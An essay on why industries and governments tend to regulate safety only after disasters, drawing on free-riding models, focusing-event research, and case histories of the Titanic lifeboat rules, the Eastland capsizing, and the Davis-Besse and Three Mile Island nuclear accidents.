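# Industry self-governance before and after disasters, and what it means for AI

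## What industry self-governance is and why it often waits for a disaster

Industry self-governance means rules, monitoring or shared services that competing firms set up and run themselves, with or without government backing. Management scholars usually call it industry self-regulation, and Bowen (2019), following an earlier definition by King and Lenox, describes it as the voluntary association of firms to control their collective behaviour. Firms have applied it to many issues, such as food labelling, privacy, living wages and pollution. Its strength varies widely. A trade association may publish a code and leave each member to report on its own compliance, while a self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry to set and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government regulator.

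Firms can begin such cooperation before or after the harm they want to prevent. Stallholders in a covered market cooperate proactively if they pool money for fire extinguishers before any stall has burned, and reactively if they buy them the week after a fire. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) recounts how hotel owners at Niagara Falls agreed to limit development before the scenery that drew their guests was damaged. Maine's lobster industry began to regulate itself only after the fishery had collapsed and important canneries had closed. Reactive cooperation seems to be common. In the research that Barnett and King review, a sudden worsening of a shared problem often brings rivals together.

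### Why firms wait

Part of the explanation is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' safety efforts without making any of one's own. Mancur Olson in 1965 and Garrett Hardin in 1968 argued, pessimistically, that if participation is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, each participant does better by leaving the work to others, so the arrangement should never form.

Suppose six firms make the same hazardous product. A disaster at any one of them would cost the industry $12 billion, split equally, so each firm would lose $2 billion. Joining a safety scheme costs a firm $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points. That saves the industry an expected $240 million a year (2 percent of $12 billion), but the firm's own share is only $40 million. This is less than the $100 million it would pay, so the firm stays out, and the other five do the same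 for the same reason.

Then a disaster happens, and the firm's managers come to believe that joining cuts the chance by 6 percentage points. Six percent of $2 billion is $120 million, which exceeds the fee, so the firm joins even though the true risk hasn't changed. The firm breaks even at a cut of 5 percentage points, while the industry as a whole profits from any cut above roughly 0.8 of a point. Any safety measure whose cut falls between those two figures would pay for itself for the industry, but no firm will buy it alone.

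A joint commitment would close the gap, if it held. Suppose the starting risk is high enough for six cuts of 2 points each to add up. If all six firms take part, each pays $100 million and receives $240 million in benefits, for a net gain of $140 million. But a firm that leaves while the others stay pays nothing and still receives $200 million. The agreement therefore needs a way to monitor its members and penalize leaving. Elinor Ostrom's case studies of fisheries, forests and aquifers, published in 1990, showed that people sharing a resource can sustain such agreements when they can negotiate common rules, observe one another and enforce compliance. Her work refuted the claim that such institutions cannot exist, though they remain difficult to build.

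The example also counts only the industry's own losses, while workers, neighbours and customers may bear most of the harm from an accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that analysts have traditionally treated industry's environmental impact as a pure externality, a cost that falls on outsiders and does not appear in the firm's accounts. To the extent that outsiders bear the cost, a firm has even less reason to pay than the example suggests.

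The public and governments tend to judge a whole industry by its worst firm, and this shared reputation brings some of the cost back to the industry. Outsiders cannot see inside each plant, so they treat one company's failure as evidence about all companies of the same type. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that a drug recall by one manufacturer lowered the value of a portfolio of shares in 50 rival firms by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the firm making the recall.

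Barnett and King measured the same effect in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000. For 92 accidents that injured or killed someone, they compared the share prices of other firms with chemical operations over the next five days against the prices expected from the movement of the whole market. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. Afterwards, the loss was about 1.1 percent. It became negligible once the industry had launched Responsible Care, a joint safety and outreach programme, at the end of the 1980s.

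These are small movements in noisy data, and the statistical model explains only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in share prices. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the later improvement and found no sign that they did, but they take no position on whether losses of this size moved the firms to act. Still, the sequence fits the invented example. A crisis can make a firm join a scheme by raising its estimate of the risk or by raising what it stands to lose from a rival's mistake. In the example, with the cut held at 2 points, each of the six firms would join once its own share of the loss passed $5 billion. Free-riding still persisted after Responsible Care began, because firms outside the scheme gained as much protection as its members.

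Doubt about the risk holds firms back even when nobody is trying to free-ride. A manager who asks for $100 million a year to prevent something that has never happened has little to show the board. The case is easier to make after an accident, partly for psychological reasons and partly because the accident is evidence about the risk. If engineers had estimated one accident in a thousand years and it comes in year eight, their estimate was probably wrong, and a sensible firm revises it. But firms may revise their estimates too far or revise the wrong ones, and they get this evidence only after the harm has occurred.

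Antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and an agreement to withhold an unsafe product or shut out a careless supplier can look much like a cartel. AI developers face the same difficulty. Barnett and King write that in many industries the law prevents central bodies from controlling and punishing member firms. Industry schemes therefore rely on self-reporting and peer pressure, and they lack much of the enforcement that Ostrom says lasting cooperation depends on.

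### Why governments wait too

A government could break the deadlock by making the scheme compulsory. Governments, though, have their own reasons to hold back until something goes wrong.

Legislators face more problems than they can take up. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a problem often needs a push to reach them, and he called one type of push a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, later made the idea precise enough to measure. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm, can be tied to a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats this definition as the standard one. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how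 much attention an event will draw.

Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change the leading issues in their policy field, and that organised groups then work to widen the issue or to contain it.

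However, attention does not guarantee action. School shootings in the United States dominate the political agenda but seldom change policy, because the opposing sides fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event often fails to open a window for change, that these windows are short, and that slow-building harms such as pandemics tend to reach legislators through accumulating statistics rather than a sudden shock. A new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, either. Many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes, and scholars dispute how good crisis legislation tends to be. In a later paper, Birkland called his own early theory, in which events lead to learning about the underlying problem, "rather mechanistic".

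Elections may push the same way. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county, so permanent differences between counties cannot explain the results. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and they estimated that roughly $27,000 of relief bought one additional vote. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, even when officials started and finished a project within a single presidential term.

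Yet preparedness was the better use of the money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so spending an extra $6.7 million saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar, within one cycle. They put the total savings at about $15 per dollar when they included later years and allowed for interest and the wear on flood defences and similar projects. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

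Writing on disasters often cites the $15 figure, which is an average for the dollars spent in those years. Healy and Malhotra point out that if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have saved less. The estimate is also imprecise. Their standard error is compatible with a one-cycle saving anywhere from under $2 to about $13, though even the low end is a good return.

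Voters may not be to blame. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that what voters reward in elections doesn't reveal what they want. They surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023, varying the wording and asking respondents to weigh prevention against relief, taxes and other programmes. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests that respondents weren't just giving answers they thought the interviewer would approve of.

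Their explanation is that voters don't reward prevention because they know too little about it. Relief gets television coverage, but a strengthened levee does not. They also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Legislators who believe that have little reason to advertise prevention work. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) supports the older result on electoral reward. It found that prevention plans reduced the cost of catastrophes to public budgets but brought incumbents no benefit at the next election. These findings are compatible, because voters can favour prevention without noticing who supplied it. Politicians counting votes face the same incentive whether voters are unaware of prevention work or indifferent to it, but publicity could help in the first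 case and would do little in the second.

### The motive for acting early, and the case for waiting

Firms do sometimes regulate themselves without waiting for a disaster, and one strong motive is to forestall stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this as a contest between firms and citizens. Citizens who want stricter law have to organise, gather information and lobby, and firms can make that effort not worthwhile by regulating themselves first.

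Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict pollution law would be worth $50 million to the residents near a group of factories, and that campaigning for it would cost them $20 million. They would come out $30 million ahead, so they campaign. But if the factories first do a voluntary cleanup worth $35 million to the residents, the law would add only $15 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The residents then don't campaign, and they end up $35 million ahead instead of $30 million. The factories avoid the stricter law. In a 1998 working-paper version of their article, Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which this kind of voluntary restraint leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

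They also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Firms released less where membership rose. The measure is indirect, since rising membership might also mean that customers and employees care more about pollution, but the result agrees with the theory.

The wish to forestall a law motivates firms only when they believe one is coming. An industry that has had no disaster, and whose dangers legislators have not noticed, faces little threat of legislation. The same accident often prompts both legislators and firms to act, so the voluntary code appears a few months before the bill but well after the accident. Firms are more likely to act early when a related industry has already had a disaster, or when legislators are watching for some other reason.

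David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, also gave a respectable argument for waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it, deploy it at scale and make it part of their work. Control becomes harder because other technologies develop around the first one and depend on it, so changing one means changing many.

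The dilemma means that an industry that writes its own rules early may write the wrong ones. It may spend heavily to prevent a danger that never appears while neglecting the real one, or lock in a design that later proves less safe than an alternative. Established firms may also come to favor an early rule because newcomers cannot afford to comply with it. Someone who argues for waiting until more is known may therefore be right, even if they are also making an excuse.

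Collingridge argued that because nobody can predict the effects of a new technology well, decision-makers should stop trying to pick the best course from forecasts and should prefer decisions they can easily correct. They should limit the harm from being wrong and keep alternatives available. He did not conclude that societies must wait. This remedy is much less famous than his dilemma, and Genus and Stirling (2018) remark in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more readily than they engage with his work.

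The remedy narrows the case for waiting, because Collingridge's dilemma is a strong objection to some forms of proactive cooperation and hardly an objection to others. Detailed technical standards require a lot of foresight and are hard to undo once an industry has built them into its factories. An agreement to tell one another about malfunctions requires very little foresight, because the reports supply the missing knowledge and the firms can drop the agreement if it proves useless. A rule with an expiry date falls somewhere in between.

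### Four senses of "too late"

The complaint that an industry acted too late can mean several different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

A warning may exist without reaching the people who need it. Suppose one plant has a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but didn't. Its engineers work out what happened and repair the fault, but an identical plant run by another company never hears about it. The knowledge already existed, so the industry can't use Collingridge's dilemma as an excuse. It lacked a channel for sharing that knowledge, and a reason for firms to use it despite embarrassment, legal concerns and competition. This kind of delay is probably the easiest to prevent.

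In other cases the emergency equipment did not exist. Everyone may have known that an accident was possible, but nobody had designed, paid for and tested a device to stop it once it had begun. Engineers can sometimes improvise, but the harm continues while they work. Free-riding is severe here because the equipment is expensive, sits idle in most years and would serve every firm, including those that had paid nothing towards it. Politicians have little reason to fund it either, since Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

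Sometimes new rules come quickly but fit only the last accident, and the next one is different. The United States remade much of its emergency management after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then appeared unable to cope with Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Birkland (2009) uses the case to ask whether governments draw the correct lessons from disasters or merely some lessons. He describes the pressure to "do something" after a mass-casualty event, and the most obvious thing to do is to prevent an exact repetition. Such rules can be sound and still leave an industry unprepared, because the investigation that produced them covered only one chain of causes.

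The last sense of "too late" is that nobody can undo the harm. All reactive cooperation relies on trial and error. An accident happens, the survivors study it, and the industry does better next time. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this method fails for existential risks, meaning threats that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it without ever having seen it happen. He added that reducing such a risk is a global public good, which markets will tend to undersupply because its benefits reach everyone, including those who didn't contribute. Firms facing such a risk are in the same position as the six firms before their disaster, except that no later accident can correct their estimate in time.

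## Ship safety after the Titanic: rules made in response to one accident

When the Titanic struck an iceberg in April 1912, it had 2,201 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than British law required. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, traced the rule to a table issued in 1894 by the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge of shipping. The table set the minimum number of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume, regardless of how many people it carried. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons, but the table's highest category was "10,000 and upwards", which required 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. Emigrant ships had to carry three-quarters more capacity, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet, or enough for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each. The Titanic's owners provided 216 more places than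 required, but the total was enough for only 54 percent of the people aboard that night and a third of the 3,547 the ship could lawfully carry.

The table made some sense in 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. But officials had known about the shortage of boats before then. In 1886 a committee of Board of Trade officers pointed out that the law required a ship with 1,200 people aboard to carry boats for only 216 of them. The committee recommended doubling the boats and persuading owners to add enough rafts and collapsible boats for everyone. A parliamentary committee reached a similar view in 1887.

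Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had advised against extending the table. Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, and newer ships were stronger. He thought that more boats would clutter the decks and take too long to launch, and that the extra crew to man them would have nothing to do during the crossing. He also argued that the state should hold back while owners were improving safety voluntarily. The companies had agreed on fixed routes that reduced the danger from ice and collisions, they had installed radios, and they were carrying more boats than the law required. Whether or not the owners intended it, their voluntary action forestalled a stricter rule, an effect that Maxwell and colleagues describe in theory.

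Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw some merit in this explanation but did not accept it as an excuse for 18 years of delay. The Board had begun a revision after a member of Parliament asked in November 1910 about the boats on the Olympic, the Titanic's sister ship. Early in 1911 four of its officials drafted larger scales. The strictest would have given the Titanic enough boats for everyone aboard on the night it sank, although a discount for watertight compartments could have cut this to 1,750 places. Another scale that the inquiry printed, *Proposed Extension of Boat Scale*, gave a ship of that size 26 boats and 7,900 cubic feet of boat space. With the three-quarters supplement, that is room for about 1,380 people, so even a prompt revision might have left hundreds without a place.

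### Boats for everyone

The sinking prompted an international conference, and delegates signed its report in London on 20 January 1914, as *The Seamen's Act* records. Besides setting lifeboat rules, the resulting convention on the safety of life at sea required many passenger ships to keep a continuous radio watch, because the Californian's only radio operator had been asleep while the ship lay near the Titanic. It also provided for a North Atlantic ice patrol, run by the United States and funded jointly by the shipping nations. American ships had already begun patrolling, so the patrol went ahead. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War broke out first and it never came fully into force. Governments adopted a replacement in 1929.

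Britain moved sooner on its own rules. Mersey recommended in July 1912 that every ship carry boat or raft places for all aboard, and in September the Board of Trade published draft rules that required lifeboats, stowed at or beside the davits, the small cranes that lower them. In a Commons debate that October, the shipowners' spokesman accepted that everyone should have a place but objected to the rules fixing how owners provided it (Hansard, 1912). Each boat weighed about two tons, and he warned that putting so many on the top deck would make some ships unstable in heavy seas. He said that one passenger ship, just built or still under construction, could not safely sail with the number proposed. He wanted owners to be free to use rafts and other gear instead.

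His argument served his clients. He complained in the same speech that the ballast needed to steady such ships would make them unprofitable, and he told the House that it was safer to regulate too little than too much. He could also point out that 90 percent of British steamers in the foreign passenger and emigrant trades already had lifeboat places for everyone, since the old table failed mainly on the largest ships.

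The U.S. Congress combined lifeboat rules with provisions on sailors' wages, working hours and punishment for desertion in *An Act To promote the welfare of American seamen* (1915), usually called the Seamen's Act, or the La Follette Act after its sponsor, Senator Robert La Follette. Ocean passenger ships on routes far from shore had to carry places for everyone aboard, at least 75 percent of them in lifeboats. Great Lakes steamers on routes more than three miles offshore had to meet the same standard for most of the year, but between 15 May and 15 September they needed places for only half the people aboard, and rafts or collapsible boats could supply three-fifths of those places.

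The lake companies had fought the bill. A. A. Schantz of the Detroit and Cleveland Navigation Company told a Senate committee in December 1913 that the extra equipment would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one on the Great Lakes to capsize. *The public safety at sea provisions of the seamen's bill* (1914), which supported the bill, answered objections about excursion boats by arguing that no vessel should leave port so crowded that it had no space for lifeboats, and that crews could stow some boats on deck and slide them into place. This reply covered where to put the boats but did not address their weight, which was the more serious problem.

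### The Eastland

On the morning of 24 July 1915, employees of the Western Electric Company and their families boarded the excursion steamer Eastland in Chicago for a picnic across Lake Michigan. The ship leaned away from the dock, righted itself, and leaned again. At 7:28 it reached 45 degrees, and within about two minutes it lay on its side in 20 feet of water, still tied up. Nobody had time to launch a lifeboat. *Remembering The Eastland* (Christensen, 2015) gives a death toll of 844, including 841 passengers. The local historical society gives the same total, but other published counts vary more widely (US Deadly Events, *Crowded SS Steamer Eastland rolls-over at dock*).

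The Eastland had frightened people for more than a decade. A yard that otherwise built freighters completed the ship in 1903. The yard seems to have shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck after calculating its stability. Neither the builders nor the inspectors then carried out an inclining test, which the law did not require. In this test, engineers shift known weights across a deck and measure how far the ship leans. The ship depended on ballast tanks that had no gauges, so the engineers estimated the water in them by how long the pumps had been running. In July 1904 the ship nearly capsized with about 3,000 people aboard, and inspectors afterwards ordered its officers to keep water in the tanks at all times. As its reputation worsened, the owners took out half-page newspaper advertisements offering a reward to anyone who could prove it unseaworthy.

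After the Titanic sank, the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that licensed passenger ships, began to base its lifeboat requirements on the number of passengers instead of tonnage. The limit for one ship, the Eastland, fell from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the 1913 season. In the spring of 1915, its owners laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete over rotting wood on lower decks. They expected the Seamen's Act to reduce the passenger limit further, and in early July they added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing an estimated 10 to 14 tons, to the top deck. An inspector then raised the limit to 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. Nobody calculated how the concrete or the added boats and rafts affected the ship's stability.

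### How far the lifeboats were to blame

Hilton (1995), in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic*, argued that the alterations and the extra lifeboats and rafts had made the ship unstable enough to roll over. His case rests on the ship's metacentric height, the distance from its centre of gravity up to a point called the metacentre. A ship that leans slightly will right itself as long as its centre of gravity is below the metacentre, and the distance between the two determines how strongly it does so. Adding weight high on the ship raises the centre of gravity and shortens the distance. According to Smithsonian magazine, in *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, Hilton thought two to four feet was normal for a loaded ship of this kind, while the Eastland had four inches.

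An invented example shows why a few tons could matter. If the owners of a 2,000-ton ship add 12 tons of boats 25 feet above its centre of gravity, the centre of gravity rises by 300/2,012 of a foot, or just under two inches. This would barely affect a ship with a three-foot margin of stability, but a ship with only six inches would lose almost a third of its margin.

The boats also entitled the owners to carry more people. The passenger limit in July 1915 was 500 higher than in 1913. At an average of 140 pounds each, 500 extra passengers would weigh 35 tons, at least twice as much as the new boats and rafts, and many would stand on the upper decks. Contemporaries disagreed about how much this mattered. A 1915 account reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes attributes the accident to the state of the ballast tanks, and reports that competent authorities did not think the number of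 passengers had much to do with it.

Some later accounts overstate how much the lifeboats mattered. In *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?*, the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum uses the ship's name for safety improvements that make things less safe, and states that the Eastland had lifeboat capacity for everyone aboard. By Christensen's figures, it had 11 lifeboats and 37 rafts with places for 776 people, about 30 percent of the number it was permitted to carry. The ship had started with six lifeboats, and its owners added two more in 1905, seven years before the Titanic sank.

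The Seamen's Act was not directly responsible either, although History News Network's *The Eastland Disaster, An Overlooked Sequel to the Titanic* (2005) claims it was. The lifeboat section was due to start on 1 July 1915, but another section delayed the Act's application to American ships until November, eight months after its passage. The Eastland's equipment did not meet even the lenient summer rule, which would have required places for about 1,285 of the 2,570 people allowed aboard. A dispatch in Marine Review (1915), a shipping trade paper, said that the Act was not in effect and had no bearing on the disaster. The dispatch was attacking people who wanted to use the deaths to prevent the Act's repeal, so it isn't a neutral source, but the dates support it on the first point. The owners' expectations about the Act influenced events, as did the inspection rules already in force.

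In *The Eastland* (1935), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld findings that the ship was seaworthy and capsized because the engineer had mishandled the ballast tanks. This is weaker evidence against Hilton than it appears, because the case concerned whether the owners could limit what they paid to victims' families, and the court accepted the lower court's findings of fact if any substantial evidence supported them. A ship also has a design problem if it can capsize when one man misjudges how much water is in tanks without gauges.

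The lifeboats seem to have been a contributing cause but not the main one. The ship had nearly capsized in 1904 without them, and the concrete was two to six times heavier than the July equipment, although it lay lower. The post-Titanic rules made matters worse because they tied permission to carry passengers to the number of boats without requiring anyone to check stability. After the disaster, the Commerce Secretary asked a senior inspector whether his staff could calculate metacentric height, and the inspector said they could not.

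Within two weeks of the deaths, Chicago required stability tests for large lake passenger steamers. On 5 August, workers piled 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each on one side of the Christopher Columbus, which leaned a safe 12 degrees. Federal law took longer to change. Congress gave senior inspectors the power to cut passenger limits in February 1917, but proposals for a board of naval architects to approve ship designs were delayed for years. Christensen credits the eventual reforms, along with better ships and crews, for the absence of any comparable loss of life on an American passenger vessel since 1915. That record is encouraging, but we can't use it to separate the effect of the rules from that of everything else that changed.

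### Whether to legislate in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued that laws passed in a crisis tend to be badly designed and hard to repeal. Her main example, in a 2005 article, was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. She reviewed research on several of its central requirements, such as fully independent audit committees and limits on what else auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and found little evidence that they would improve companies' performance or accounts. Congress had adopted ideas that advocates were promoting before the scandals, with little debate about whether they worked. In a later article, *Regulating in the Dark*, she extended the argument to financial legislation generally, writing that legislators must act when they know least about what went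 wrong and that the American system makes their mistakes hard to undo. She proposed that such laws expire unless Congress renews them after a review.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in 2012 that waiting for a calmer time usually means getting no law at all. Drawing on Mancur Olson's work on free-riding, he argued that investors rarely organise because they are numerous and each has little at stake, while banks and companies lobby all the time. A crisis briefly reverses this, because the public is angry and politicians can gain by taking up its cause. Afterwards attention fades, the industry regains its influence over regulators and legislators, and enforcement weakens. Coffee therefore distrusted expiry dates for such laws, which would reopen them when their opponents were strongest again.

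The history of the lifeboats partly supports both Coffee and Romano. Britain was advised in 1886 and 1887 to provide for everyone aboard, but it did not change its lifeboat table until a disaster forced it to, much as Coffee would predict. The Seamen's Act is similar to what Romano describes, because it combined a response to the Titanic with labour reforms that sailors wanted anyway. But haste cannot explain the Act's weaknesses. Congress passed it almost three years after the sinking, when the Senate had already received the warning about capsizing. Legislators had a reason to discount that warning, since it came from companies that would save money if the bill failed. An inclining test could have settled the question without relying on the shipowners' word.

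*Policy Shock*, a 2017 volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, casts doubt on any general claim about crisis legislation. Its case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises found responses ranging from cosmetic changes to new agencies and much stricter standards. A crisis made reform possible, but existing institutions and the way people explained the crisis helped determine what followed. The editors recommended that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate disasters, so that lawmakers would have the knowledge Romano finds missing while the political opportunity Coffee describes was still open.

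Some laws made in a crisis have lasted well. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require companies to test medicines for safety before selling them, and officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. Reformers had been pressing for a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and passed the bill in 1938.

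The requirement that companies provide evidence of safety still underlies American drug regulation. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a government drug reviewer, used it to keep thalidomide off the American market while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. If Congress had only banned diethylene glycol in medicines, it would have prevented a repetition of 1937 but done nothing about thalidomide. The requirement it chose applied to any danger a drug might pose. The lifeboat rules, by contrast, prescribed equipment without requiring anyone to show that a ship could carry it.

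## Nuclear power: the warning before Three Mile Island and the institute founded after it

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators then shut off the emergency cooling water because an instrument led them to think the reactor had too much. They found the open valve in time, and nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake in very similar circumstances, and about half of the reactor core melted. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which scholars often treat as the strongest example of industry self-governance.

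Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. In this type of reactor, pumps push water past the hot fuel and on to steam generators, where it heats a second loop of water. High pressure keeps the water in the first loop from boiling. A tank connected to that loop, called the pressurizer, holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer.

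This works for most leaks, because the level and the pressure fall together. But if the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the falling pressure lets water elsewhere in the loop boil, and the steam pushes water up into it. The level in the pressurizer then rises while the reactor loses water.

### Twenty-one minutes at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, described the event that December in *Current Events* (1977), its newsletter meant to spread operating experience. The reactor was at 9.5 percent of full power and was not generating electricity. At 9:34 p.m., a false signal cut the flow of water to one of the two steam generators. About a minute later, the low water level in that generator triggered a control system that closed the main steam valves, and the reactor lost its usual way of shedding heat.

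The pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch and the relief valve opened. The valve should have stayed open until the pressure dropped by 50 pounds, but a relay was missing from its control circuit, so it opened and closed nine times in rapid succession and jammed open the tenth time. A separate NRC account records nine open and close signals in 40 seconds. An operator shut down the reactor two minutes after the false signal, and a minute later the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps. At about six minutes the water in the loop began to boil, and by nine minutes the level in the pressurizer was back to its earlier peak.

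The operators stopped the emergency pumps early in the event because they saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved thought this was right. Babcock & Wilcox had taught them never to let the pumps fill the pressurizer completely, because that would remove the steam cushion that controls the pressure. A trainee who broke this rule failed the company's certification exam. After 21 minutes, the operators discovered the open valve and closed a second valve in the same line. By then the pressure had fallen to 875 pounds per square inch.

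The newsletter's account leaves out that the operators had turned off the emergency cooling. The NRC filed the event under "valve malfunctions", although the same issue has a heading for operator error, which it used for an accidental release of water at a plant in Nebraska. The NRC concluded that the public had been in no danger. An engineer at another utility could have learned from the newsletter about the missing relay and the jammed valve, but not about the misleading water level.

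Derivan's account suggests how this happened. The person most responsible for writing the plant's own report had been in the control room and, having had the same training, saw no error to report. The NRC's regional office objected to the omission. The industry had a channel for reporting near misses, but the people who filled in the reports didn't recognise the most important fact.

### Where the warnings stopped

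Some engineers did recognise it. On 1 November 1977 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly wrote a memo pointing out that the operators had stopped the pumps without regard to the pressure. He suggested new guidelines and asked colleagues for their thoughts. Nine days later another employee, Walters, replied that he had checked with the training department and thought the operators had responded correctly. He assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, but in this incident they had not. Derivan, who first saw the full reply more than 35 years later, also faults Kelly's memo for not saying clearly that the level had behaved in a way nobody expected.

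The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, published its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* in October 1979. The report quotes a later, stronger warning from a memo that a company engineer wrote more than a year before the accident. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had occurred at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer asked for more precise instructions to operators. The Commission found that this request "fell between the cracks" and that acting on it could have prevented the accident.

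The regulator had similar warnings. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the agency did not notify the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, independently worked out the problem of rising level and falling pressure. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never told its customers about his concern. It also hadn't told them that relief valves at its plants had stuck open nine times before Three Mile Island.

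Free-riding explains little of this, because sending a page of instructions to a handful of customers would have cost almost nothing, and Babcock & Wilcox stood to lose heavily from an accident at any of its reactors. The Kemeny Commission blamed poor communication within and among the companies, and found a similar problem at the NRC. It thought the agency was so preoccupied with licensing that overall safety came second. The Commission noted that once the NRC had labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, the agency could license an individual plant without resolving it. The NRC's reviews also focused on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 study for its predecessor had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage.

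A letter from the manufacturer might not have been enough, either. At Three Mile Island, technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants, and nobody had told them how to do it. A report could take several months to reach the right person, and the training department might take several more to read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

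### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running close to full power when it lost the normal water supply to its steam generators. Valves that should have let in the backup supply were closed, possibly since a test two days earlier. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and failed to close again.

The operators believed the valve had closed because of an indicator light in the control room. The company had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but it showed only that a signal to close had been sent. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve could have revealed the leak, but the pipe had been hot for weeks and the company had ignored its own procedure for that condition. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant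 ones, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell an hour and a half behind.

The emergency pumps started automatically. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water and steam escaped for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Commission estimated that the metal tubes holding the fuel had failed in 90 percent of the rods and that some fuel had exceeded 4,000°F. It concluded that if the operators had not cut the flow, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open. Nearly all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

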